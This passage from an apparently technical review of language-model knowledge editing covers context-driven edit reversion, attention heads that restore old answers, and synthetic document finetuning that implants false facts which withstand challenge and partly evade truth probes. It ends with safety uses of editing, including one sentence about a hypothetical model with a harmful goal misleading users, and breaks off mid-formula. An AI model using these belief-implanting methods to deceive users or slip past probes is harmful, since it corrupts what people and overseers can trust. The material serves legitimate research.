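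These rates describe a test set of edits selected because they had reverted, not all edits. Xie and colleagues took facts that the unedited model knew, edited them with ROME and kept only the cases in which a context brought back the old answer. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and merged the results. Every case had therefore already reverted under at least one of the three editors, so the editors' rates should add up to at least 100 percent. For Llama they add up to 143, 136 and 109 percent in the three columns. Even if only one edit in a thousand ever reverted, at least one editor would fail on at least a third of the cases in a set built this way.

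The rates for AlphaEdit, PMET, R-ROME and fine-tuning, which were not used to choose the cases, measure how often these methods fail where another editor has already failed. The high rates for AlphaEdit and PMET suggest that certain combinations of fact and context are hard for locate-then-edit methods in general, but the rates don't show how common those combinations are.

### How easily a prompt sways an unedited model

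Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of the frequency in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, because they tested 1,000 edits without this kind of filter. They put one sentence before each prompt. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might be "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." An edit counted as successful if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one.

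They also ran the unedited model, which Xie and colleagues do not report doing. In the table, "new answer" means "soccer" even for the unedited model, for which that answer is wrong. The last column averages five tests of general ability.

| Editor of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New answer, no context (%) | New answer after a sentence naming the old one (%) | New answer after a sentence naming the new one (%) | General ability |
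|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.4 | 40.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 93.6 | 47.1 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 48.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 95.3 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 16.6 |

A sentence that named the old answer cut MEMIT's success by 44.5 points. That is a serious weakness, but a sentence that named a wrong answer also made the unedited model give that answer 40.1 percent of the time, up from 1.3 percent. A single sentence therefore overrode facts learned in ordinary training almost as often as edited ones.

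The comparison is rough. The sentence about Jordan's school days is evidence for basketball, while the corresponding soccer sentence says only that many athletes move from soccer to other sports. The edited model was therefore given stronger evidence against its answer. The scoring is also strict, since a model that answers "soccer" and later mentions basketball fails. Damage from the 1,000 edits may also have contributed to the result. *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad* (2026) found that repeated editing changes how much a model relies on a document in the prompt, even for unedited facts.

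EMMET and fine-tuning look far more stable than MEMIT, but they also destroyed most of the model's general ability, and a model that can no longer make good use of its prompt may be harder to distract. Park and colleagues' own editor, CoRE, improved modestly on MEMIT without that damage. While searching for the value that produces the new answer, CoRE places different sentences before the prompt and penalizes differences between the resulting hidden states. After a sentence naming the old answer, CoRE's edits succeeded 55.4 percent of the time, nine points above MEMIT's rate.

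Unedited models also favour irrelevant words from the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, they found that putting even one random word before a question made the model more likely to answer with that word. Such words usually had probabilities between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, and including them in the context could raise those probabilities 10 to 100 times. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models, though it was weaker in larger ones.

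A random word usually remains improbable even after such a boost. An old answer has a better chance if the edit has left it some probability. Suppose an edited model gives the new answer 60 percent and the old one 5 percent. A context that makes the old answer 20 times as likely relative to the new one reverses their order, because 5 × 20 is more than 60. Ordinary entrainment could therefore produce many of the reversions that Xie and colleagues found. Researchers could find out how many by repeating an unrelated answer before the same prompts in both the edited and the unedited model.

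### The route by which the old answer returns

Xie and colleagues traced the reversions by running an edited model on the plain prompt and copying in hidden states from a run that began with the context. Copying them in at the last token of the subject's name lowered the new answer's probability, mainly when the states were from early layers. Copying in late-layer states at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

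The logit lens showed that the context reduced the new answer's probability at the subject's last token in early layers, roughly layers 5 to 15 in Llama. The old answer still ranked below the new one there, so the context seems to weaken the edit without restoring the old fact. This is probably because text before the subject's name changes the key to which these editors tie the new answer.

The old answer entered later, through attention. In certain late layers, such as layer 27 of Llama, its probability under the lens was much higher in the output of attention than in the input. Feed-forward networks lowered that probability. The researchers then looked for attention heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 10 percent, and set those heads to zero.

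| Model | Editor | Old answer, before (%) | Old answer, heads removed (%) | New answer, before (%) | New answer, heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.17 | 35.58 | 16.49 | 20.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 56.90 | 37.36 | 15.68 | 18.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.83 | 36.52 | 11.84 | 17.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.54 | 32.40 | 12.21 | 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.71 | 39.99 | 13.99 | 21.40 |
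| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.03 | 37.25 | 13.79 | 22.24 |

The heads clearly contribute to the old answer, but removing them doesn't restore the edit. In Llama edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell by 21.6 points and the new answer's rose by only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words. On average, the old answer remained more probable than the new one in all six settings. This fits the finding that the context had already weakened the edit in earlier layers. Some decline in the old answer's probability was expected, since the researchers chose these heads because they promoted that answer. Removing the same number of other late heads would show how much of the decline was specific to these heads.

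### What the singular vectors add

To see what a head contributes, Xie and colleagues split its output matrix W into simpler parts by singular value decomposition. If x is the head's input, its output is

Wx = Σ λᵢuᵢ, with λᵢ = σᵢ(vᵢ·x)

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and adds that much of a direction uᵢ, called a left singular vector, to the output. The model's weights determine these vectors, and the input determines only how much of each one the head uses.

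The researchers removed one vector at a time and measured how far the old answer's lens probability fell. They then took the 5 percent of vectors whose removal lowered it most, added up their contributions and read the sum with the lens. For one head in layer 27 of Llama edited with ROME, the top five words in this reading included the old answer in 64.39 percent of cases and the new answer in 4.55 percent. Removing these vectors while the model ran lowered the old answer's probability from 61.41 to 52.80 percent and raised the new one's from 16.12 to 20.48 percent.

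The contrast between 64 and 5 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked vectors that raised the old answer's probability, so the old answer was bound to do well when they read those vectors back. A fair comparison would also select vectors for the new answer in the same way. Removing the vectors from the running model is a better test, and it had a modest effect.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and vectors contain the original knowledge. The heads may instead copy the old answer from the prompt. Two of the three contexts always include that answer, and the third, a Wikipedia summary, usually does. Niu and colleagues found that 3 to 10 percent of heads account for contextual entrainment, and that setting them to zero made a model answer much as it would without the distracting context. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared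 Interventions*, searched for such heads in unedited Llama-3.1-8B with prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Removing one set of 80 heads more than undid the average harm from the distracting sentence across 19 kinds of relation. Heads that work across so many relations probably don't each store particular facts. If they are largely the same heads that bring back old answers after an edit, the reversions are weak evidence about what the edit left stored in the model.

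One of Xie and colleagues' experiments counts against the idea that late attention heads only copy the answer from the prompt. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget certain facts, then searched for strings that made it answer anyway. Late attention heads again promoted the old answer, and removing the top 5 percent of their vectors cut its probability from 53.95 to 35.12 percent. A string found this way needn't contain the answer, so the heads may have been recalling it instead. But the experiment covered only 50 prompts, and the model had been trained to forget facts rather than edited.

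### Old facts that survive an edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence, in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, that the old fact remains in the model. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B with ROME and MEMIT. For each combination of model and editor, they trained one mask, which sets some weights in an edited layer to zero, on many edits and tested it on edits not used in training. The masks zeroed 4.5 to 15.3 percent of the layer's weights. With a mask, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 percent of the test edits, compared with at most 7.2 percent without one.

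The masks contained no information about the unseen facts, so the old answers must have come from the model. This is not very surprising, since ROME changes only one matrix. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, Holmov and colleagues also found that later feed-forward networks behaved much as they did for unedited facts, while attention in later layers strongly promoted the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 4.5 percent for an original answer and 87 percent for one inserted by ROME. They conclude that edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, and that this explains why related facts don't change. However, they tested the masks only on the edited facts, so their explanation for related facts remains a hypothesis.

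An edit can leave the old fact in place without being shallow, because a model still needs a function's old name to answer questions about older releases.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found a similar division of roles in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers before and after an edit. Attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one. The pattern was broadly the same for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a new fact supplied only in the prompt. Strong promotion by late attention therefore isn't evidence that an edit to the weights is superficial, because it also occurs when the new fact is only in the prompt.

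### Comparing an edited fact with ordinary ones

Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, asked whether an edited fact looks like other facts inside the model. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to London. They collected facts about London, such as that the River Thames flows through it, from the public database Wikidata. They kept the ones the model could complete correctly and recorded its hidden states just before it produced "London". They then compared these with the edited model's states after "Eiffel Tower is located in".

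One study examined 1,000 CounterFact edits made with ROME. In three-dimensional plots of hidden states for examples from GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the reference facts spread out gradually from layer to layer. The edited fact followed a separate path, and the gap was already visible in the middle layers.

The logit lens also showed that the probability of "London" rose gradually through the layers for ordinary facts about London, but jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off for the edited fact. Jeong and colleagues interpret the jump as a shortcut that produces the target word without the model's usual reasoning.

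Their editor, STEAM, adds a step to ROME or a similar method. For each layer l, it averages the hidden states of up to 64 reference facts to get an anchor, φ(l). When the editor searches for the value that will produce "London", it also minimizes

L = (1/n) Σ [1 − cos(h(l), φ(l))]

where the sum runs over n middle layers and h(l) is the edited fact's hidden state. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the extra term pulls the edited fact toward the average London fact.

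The main gain was on chained questions. For example, after an edit that makes Skype an Apple product, a model is asked who founded the company that created Skype.

| Model | Editor | Chained questions, without STEAM (%) | Chained questions, with STEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 32.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-J | R-ROME | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | R-ROME | 44.8 | 47.3 |
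| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 42.8 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | R-ROME | 41.7 | 47.4 |

Scores for efficacy, rephrasings and unrelated facts hardly changed. With PMET and all 816 test edits in GPT-J at once, the gain on chained questions was 1.6 points. The improvements are all in the same direction, but they are small, and more than half of the chained questions were still answered incorrectly. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, since the paper reports two different scores for GPT-J, 37.0 and 35.7 percent, for what it describes as the same setting, with alignment in layers 13 to 18 and the same weight on the extra term.

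### Similar hidden states and different answers

STEAM trains the edit to increase the cosine similarity between edited and reference facts, and Jeong and colleagues then measure that same similarity. They take the increase as a sign of genuine semantic integration. It shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model understands the new fact.

Two hidden states can be very similar and still lead to different answers. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If later layers use only the second number, and a positive value means "London" and a negative one "Paris", the two states produce different answers. Conversely, two states can look far apart because of differences that later layers ignore.

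Some distance between the edited and reference facts is also natural, because a hidden state may still carry information about the subject and the question, and the Eiffel Tower is a different kind of subject from a river. A fair baseline would take a fact that the unedited model already gets right, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, and measure how close its hidden state is to the average for other facts about Paris. Jeong and colleagues instead compare the unedited Paris fact with the London average, which shows how similar unrelated facts are but not how closely an ordinary fact should match its own group. The sudden jump in the lens probability needs a baseline too. Because ROME makes new answers unusually probable, the jump should be compared with the pattern for ordinary facts to which the model gives equally high probability.

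The scores on chained questions are better evidence than the cosines, because they measure what the model can do with the fact. But they could improve just because the hidden state now contains more about Apple, which helps when the next step is to name Apple's founders. That is useful, but it needn't help the model recognize when "Apple" would be wrong. Asking the model who owned Skype before the change of ownership would test this.

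STEAM also requires the model to have already learned enough facts about the new answer. Jeong and colleagues dropped edits with fewer than 32 usable references, which left 816 of 1,031 edits for GPT-J. An invented name such as math.square_root has no references because the model has learned no facts about it.

### Edited code models

Researchers studying the inside of code models have mostly looked for where to make a change. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024) studied their feed-forward layers and reported that a concept could be edited there without harming general performance. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired three models of 1 to 9 billion parameters after real and benchmark changes to Python and Rust functions. Their method, ASTRA, goes through a correct solution and finds each token that the model would get wrong or only narrowly get right.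 It then changes a small set of neurons, mostly in late layers, so that the correct token scores well above every other token. For example, a release has removed the `loop` argument from the function `wait_for`. At the point where the call should end, the model scores a comma highest, and ASTRA raises the score of the closing parenthesis above it.

On average, 66.7 percent of the models' programs passed their tests after repair, up from 20.1 percent before. The test exercise was a reworded version of the one used for the repair, so a model could pass by reproducing the solution it had just learned. Internal measurements show that the neurons that contribute most to an error are mostly not the ones best suited to correcting it. When the researchers ranked neurons in both ways, only 15 to 20 percent of those at the top of either list were at the top of both. These measurements show where a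 repair can be made, but not whether the model has learned what the changed function does or is only reproducing the solution.

No published study seems to have used these tools to test whether a code model edited to use a function's new name also represents what the function does. The evidence on renamed functions therefore comes from the programs that edited models write, as in the tests by Chhetri and colleagues.

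The edit that makes `max(nums)` return a value and its index would suit a study of hidden states, since an adapted model should add `[0]` when a program needs only the value. A researcher could copy the edited model's hidden state at the closing parenthesis into the unedited model, which would not normally write `[0]` there. If the unedited model then wrote `[0]` in various new programs, the copied state would carry usable information about what the function returns.

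## Whether training on a fact's implications goes deeper

A narrow edit trains a model on one statement, and the model may or may not learn what follows from it. Researchers can instead train the model on many texts that use the new fact, to teach it the consequences too. *CodeUpdateArena* gave some reason to expect this to work better, because in its experiments training on a function's documentation had almost no effect, while training on solved problems helped a good deal.

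Training on a fact's implications predates the current methods. In 2023, Shankar Padmanabhan and others used distillation. They gave one copy of a model the new fact in its prompt and had it continue texts about the fact. They then trained a second copy, without the fact in its prompt, to match the first copy's next-token probabilities. In deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and others introduced in 2024, a model writes statements that follow from a fact or contradict it, and is then trained on a consistent set of them. Slocum and colleagues group both with methods that reinforce a claim mostly through paraphrases and other sentence-level variations, whereas their own experiments use whole documents.

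### From one fact to 40,000 documents

In synthetic document finetuning, a model trains on many generated documents that take a fact for granted. Anthropic uses the technique as one step in aligning its Claude models. For the invented change from math.sqrt to math.square_root, it would go like this:

1. A researcher describes the change in several paragraphs, which Slocum and colleagues call a universe context. These might explain that Python's developers wanted more readable names, that the old call now causes an error, that the function still takes one number, and that numpy.sqrt keeps its name.
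2. A language model lists the kinds of document in which the change could come up, such as release notes, textbooks and forum threads. It then proposes specific documents of each kind.
3. The language model writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them. One might be a forum answer to a student whose old script has stopped working. Another might be a statistics lesson that calls math.square_root without comment.
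4. The researcher puts a short tag at the start of each document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. The model to be edited trains on the mixture, by predicting each token from the ones before it.

If the tag takes up the first s tokens of a document x, the loss for that document is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens after position s. The model therefore reads the tag but doesn't learn to produce it. Slocum and colleagues added the tag because models trained without it tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

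Unlike ROME's objective, the documents can specify where the new answer would be wrong. For example, if a release history contains the sentence "Before this release, the function was called math.sqrt", the model has to predict the old name there.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see which features mattered. Documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated its content directly. Realism and the apparent authority of the people and institutions in the text mattered much less. For the same number of tokens, plain expository passages about the fact did worse than documents with a fictional setting and format.

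### Twenty-four false facts in a larger model

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is five to ten times the size of most models used in editing research. The researchers implanted 24 facts, one at a time, and grouped them by how plausible they should be to the model.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
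| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the end of the training data | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Event after the end of the training data | 5 | An uprising in Syria in December 2024 failed to topple Assad |

The researchers compared prompting, mechanistic editing and training on synthetic documents. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and edited these into the model with AlphaEdit. For the third method, they trained the model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages per fact.

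| Measure | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant tasks | Strong | Weak | Strong, except for some implausible facts |
| Stability under challenge | Weak | Weak | Strong, except for some implausible facts |
| Standard truth probe | Strong, except for the least plausible facts | Weak | Strong, except for the least plausible facts |
| Probe trained on implanted facts | Weak | Weak | Strong only for the most plausible facts |

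### Use in distant tasks

Slocum and colleagues measured generality with practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, the practical tasks included the smart-oven program. One question about consequences was about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and one Fermi estimate was about a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens should wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

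Prompting and synthetic documents both made the model use most of the facts in these tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly did not. Some effects extended to distantly related topics. For instance, after training on the inverse cube law, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the model gave answers in line with the false facts just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. It is therefore unlikely to have learned only a link between English phrases and English answers.

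The facts about recent events are weaker evidence than the others. The researchers chose real events that had surprised people and implanted versions in which the events didn't happen, so even the unedited model often favoured the false version.

AlphaEdit also wasn't built for this task. It links a short subject to a short object, and a clause such as one about the "surprisingly narrow margin" of the Kansas vote doesn't divide neatly into the two. The researchers tried many rewrites of each claim, but adding more gave no consistent improvement. Their result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story of several paragraphs. It is weaker evidence about a one-line change such as a rename, although AlphaEdit has done badly on the consequences of short edits too.

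A separate experiment isolates the effect of varied text better than the comparison with AlphaEdit does, because it kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on tests of the fact's consequences.

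### Challenges and longer reasoning

Prompting worked as well as training on synthetic documents in distant tasks, but less well once someone disputed the fact. One prompted model answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When asked what was false in that answer, it replied that voters had rejected the amendment, with 59 percent against. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the implanted fact, even after four rounds of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet, and often defended it with details from the universe context.

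Reasoning for longer had almost no effect on how often an edited model gave the false answer. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They told it to look for contradictions and question what it knew, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. When the model favored one answer early in its reasoning, it later switched in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

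This kind of stability is useful if the edit records a real change, but the experiment can't distinguish a fact the model has integrated well from one it would keep regardless of the evidence. An ideal test would give the model good evidence against some implanted facts and poor evidence against others, then check whether it abandons only the facts that the good evidence contradicts.

Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained close to 60 percent of the variation in success between facts. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models took up six of the false facts at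 least as readily as smaller ones.

Renaming math.sqrt to math.square_root would be an interesting case for this forecast. Nothing in mathematics or computing rules out the new name, but math.sqrt appears so often in a code model's training data that the model may give the new name a very low probability.

### Comparison with genuine knowledge

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 35 of the edited Llama to tell true statements from false ones. They used 200 statements that classified real things, such as whether a text describes a company or a plant. An implanted fact passed if the probe labeled the false version true and the original version false. Most facts passed whether they were implanted with synthetic documents or by prompting. Since prompted models readily abandoned the same facts when challenged, passing this test can't be a sign of deep change.

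In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. They added 20 facts to the test that they had not implanted, and trained probes to find any direction that separated the false from the true. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts. When the facts were implanted with synthetic documents, the only false ones the probes missed were all those set after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

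Detection doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false, because the probe may respond to something else about the training text. When the researchers broke one probe down into simpler features, some concerned false claims, as expected, but others concerned hypothetical scenarios, or whether something was normal or surprising. The generated documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have responded to their style. Including true facts implanted in the same way guards against this, but only if the documents about true facts used such words equally often.

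### Training that carries over to new facts

Generating thousands of documents for every change is laborious, and two more recent methods try to teach the spreading itself. *PropMEND* (2025) adapts the hypernetwork of MEND. Each training example pairs a new fact f with questions qⱼ about its consequences and their answers aⱼ. If g is the gradient from training on f, and H is the hypernetwork, the aim in outline is to minimize

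−Σ log P(aⱼ | qⱼ; θ − H(g))

MEND is trained to make the edited model give the new answer, whereas *PropMEND* trains for answers that follow from the new fact. On RippleEdits, *PropMEND* did substantially better than earlier methods on questions whose answers don't appear in that fact. It also outperformed them on a second data set, built to test subjects and relations outside its training. The second result matters more, because a hypernetwork might learn to handle only the types of question in its training set.

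In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with a short statement of the relevant fact before each document. They then put a fact the model had never trained on in the same position in the prompt and asked questions about it. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts.

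The new facts in that test came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 false claims from RippleEdits and FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, the rate rose from about 16 percent after 100 training facts to about 60 percent after 4,000. On claims from the researchers' own generator, it rose from about 54 to about 76 percent.

The training included no documents about these new facts, so the model can't have memorized their consequences. But the fact was in the prompt, and models can often reason from a prompt without special training. Part of the gain came from a change in how the model referred to the fact. After the training, Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on the new facts in about 90 percent of cases, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent. Citing the prompt is hardly evidence against a model's grasp of the fact. For someone who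 wants a model to use a function's new name, it doesn't matter whether the model also cites the prompt.

On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the method did almost as well as models trained on documents about each fact separately, except for events after the training data ended. It did worse on practical tasks and when a user pushed back. A further round of reinforcement learning raised the scores, but it rewarded much the same behaviour that the tests measure, so those scores are less informative.

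### When the documents don't change behaviour

The results of Slocum and colleagues don't extend to every kind of content. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations in which a speaker stated liberal or conservative views did affect a practical task, a test of gender bias, although the effect on the models' answers weakened as the questions moved further from politics.

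These findings may conflict less with the cake-baking results than they seem to. A program for an oven needs a temperature, and a model that accepts 450 °F as correct has an obvious number to use. Facts about the gig economy don't imply any particular action as directly, so a model could have absorbed them and still have no reason to do the task differently.

The format alone doesn't determine the outcome either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that training on synthetic documents improved a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than training on instructions and replies did (77 versus 40 percent on their benchmark). The documents also increased the model's concern for people. The comparison with a renamed function is loose, because these documents were meant to change a model's values rather than teach it a fact.

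### The price of broader training

A ROME edit needs little more than one sentence. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of generated text per fact, which cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At the higher price, documents for all 834 changes between two versions of Android would cost about $67,000, not counting training. Smaller sets can be enough, since models typically began to adopt a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and 2,000 would cost about $4. Less plausible facts needed more documents. One such fact was a supposed programming habit of skipping code marked "ignore below". When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, the share of answers in line with that fact fell from 80 to 50 percent.

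The training is also less precise than a narrow edit is meant to be. One false fact concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Without countermeasures, the trained model sometimes mentioned the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in health policy. Adding web pages and the masked tag greatly reduced these irrelevant mentions but didn't eliminate them. Similarly, a model with an edit about math.square_root might mention that function in answers about rounding.

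Sutradhar and Roger report a subtler side effect. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and computed

separation = mean P(real) for real things − mean P(real) for fictional things

Separation is the average probability a model gives real things minus the average it gives fictional ones, so averages of 0.95 and 0.10 give a separation of 0.85. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and new inventions, such as a mineral called orrenite. Training on 10,000 documents about one false fact weakened the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, but its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so ordinary benchmarks would have missed the damage. All of the implanted facts were false, so the damage may come from training on fiction written as fact, in which case documents about a real software release would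 do less harm. Repeating the test after training on equally many documents about true facts would show whether this explanation is right.

### Understanding or wider coverage?

Varied documents may help because some of them already cover the fact's implications. Among 40,000 texts about baking at 450 °F, some probably discuss burns, worn-out ovens and kitchen safety, so a model later asked about safety rules in bakeries may be recalling those texts. The universe context also includes some of the implications, which makes the documents likely to cover them.

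One published answer fits this explanation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios, then asked it to improve a trading program. The request included the information that orders cluster at certain percentage levels. The model's plan included the claim's invented discoverer, an invented institute and the three percentages from the universe context. The model applied the claim to a relevant task, but most of the specific content it drew from the claim repeats the training text. The instructions for judging practical tasks also favoured such repetition, since they called for specific details that the model could not have inferred from the request.

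Another result suggests that models learn from documents without fully absorbing their meaning. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document calling it synthetic and its content false. When asked, models could easily tell from the notice that a document was untrustworthy. Training on the documents still implanted all but the least plausible facts about as well as before, even when a longer notice identified the false parts. Only training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend kept the facts from taking hold regardless of their plausibility. The objective rewards predicting the false sentences whatever precedes them, much as ROME's objective rewards predicting "English" after "is not". Models might fail to learn a qualification such as "only from the new release onward" for the same reason. None of the 24 facts tests this, because each replaces the true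 version instead of leaving it valid for an earlier period.

Wide coverage is still useful, and a model's ordinary knowledge also comes from reading about a subject in many settings. But whether a model infers a consequence or learns it from the documents matters when a task falls outside what they covered. A researcher could test this by removing one kind of consequence from the training text. For the renamed function, the documents would describe calls, errors and the reason for the change but never include an import line. The researcher would then ask the model to repair `from math import sqrt`. Comparing it with a second model, trained on the same number of documents but with import lines included, would show how much coverage adds. If the first model did nearly as well as the second, it would have inferred the consequence.

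The test should also include statements that the change makes less likely and statements it doesn't affect. A model that has learned to favour anything resembling the documents would accept too many of both kinds. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a single score won't capture the outcome, since the same model could both apply the inverse cube law and reject it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that the main difficulty is choosing what to measure.

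## What shallow adoption means for relying on an edit

A developer who edits a model needs to know how it will handle untested prompts. Passing a test supports predictions only about similar prompts. In many experiments on edited models, broader predictions would have been wrong.

| Test passed | What a developer can assume | Where a broader assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | The model gives the new answer to that wording | GRACE in Llama-2-7b: all edited prompts, 0.2% of rephrasings |
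| Each fact on its own | The model can state the new fact | MEMIT in GPT-J: recalled every fact in 91% of chains, answered 7% of the chained questions |
| Free generation | The model writes the new answer to ordinary questions | RLEdit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct: wrote 72.5% of new answers, chose 41.9% from a list |
| Programs that pass their tests | The code works in the tested environment | GPT-4 with no information about the updates: 54.1% passed, 2.7% verifiably used the update |
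| A standard truth probe | One classifier labels the new fact true | Llama 3.3 70B with the fact in its prompt: passed for most facts, then gave them up when challenged |

Published scores also average over many edits, while a developer usually cares about one. An editor that succeeds on 96 percent of rephrasings might handle every fact fairly well, or most facts perfectly and a few not at all. The developer therefore has to test the actual edit in the ways people will use the model.

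### Correcting one fact

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the completion of "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. If a web page only fills in the chancellor's name from that fixed prompt, this change is enough, and the developer needs to test little more than the prompt.

A newspaper that lets readers question the model needs much more. Readers will word the question in many ways and ask about things that depend on the answer, such as the chancellor's party. Some will ask who was chancellor in 2023, and the right answer to that is still Scholz. The developer should also check other facts about Germany, such as who its president is, because editors like ROME tend to disturb what a model says about the edited subject.

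If the newspaper's system adds archived articles to the prompt, many of those articles will call Scholz the chancellor. Park and colleagues found that even one sentence naming the old answer can make an edit fail, so the developer should repeat every question with old articles in the prompt.

### Moving a code assistant to a new API

Some failures in code are easy to notice, such as when a program calls a removed function and stops with an error. A coding agent that runs its own programs can then try again. Silent failures do more harm, as when a model replaces torch.svd with torch.linalg.svd but still transposes the result as the old function required. Tests of an edit should run whole programs, check the values they compute, and cover both the old and new releases. They should also put old code in the prompt, because an assistant mostly works in files that predate the change.

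For this use, a developer can also put documentation in the prompt instead of editing the model. *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested unedited models with full documentation in the prompt. These models wrote running code that adopted an update more than three times as often as edited models correctly adopted a change in the revised study by Chhetri and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a developer should try documentation before editing.

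### Changing a disposition that affects safety

A developer who wants a model never to help with something dangerous can't list every situation in advance. Some users will search for exceptions, and a rare failure can do serious harm.

*How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum essay from 2023, considers a chatbot that should not help anyone find poisonous mushrooms. Its developer replaces every stored fact about where they grow with a random one. The essay argues that this would probably fail outside a toy example. One missed association could leak information, and a user could paste in a document about mushrooms and ask questions about it. A model with a harmful goal could also persuade people that foraging is safe, because editing facts does not change the goal.

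Anyone who has the weights may also be able to undo the edit. Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix W′ into parts by singular value decomposition and dropped the k largest:

W′ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with the sum starting at i = k + 1 instead of i = 1

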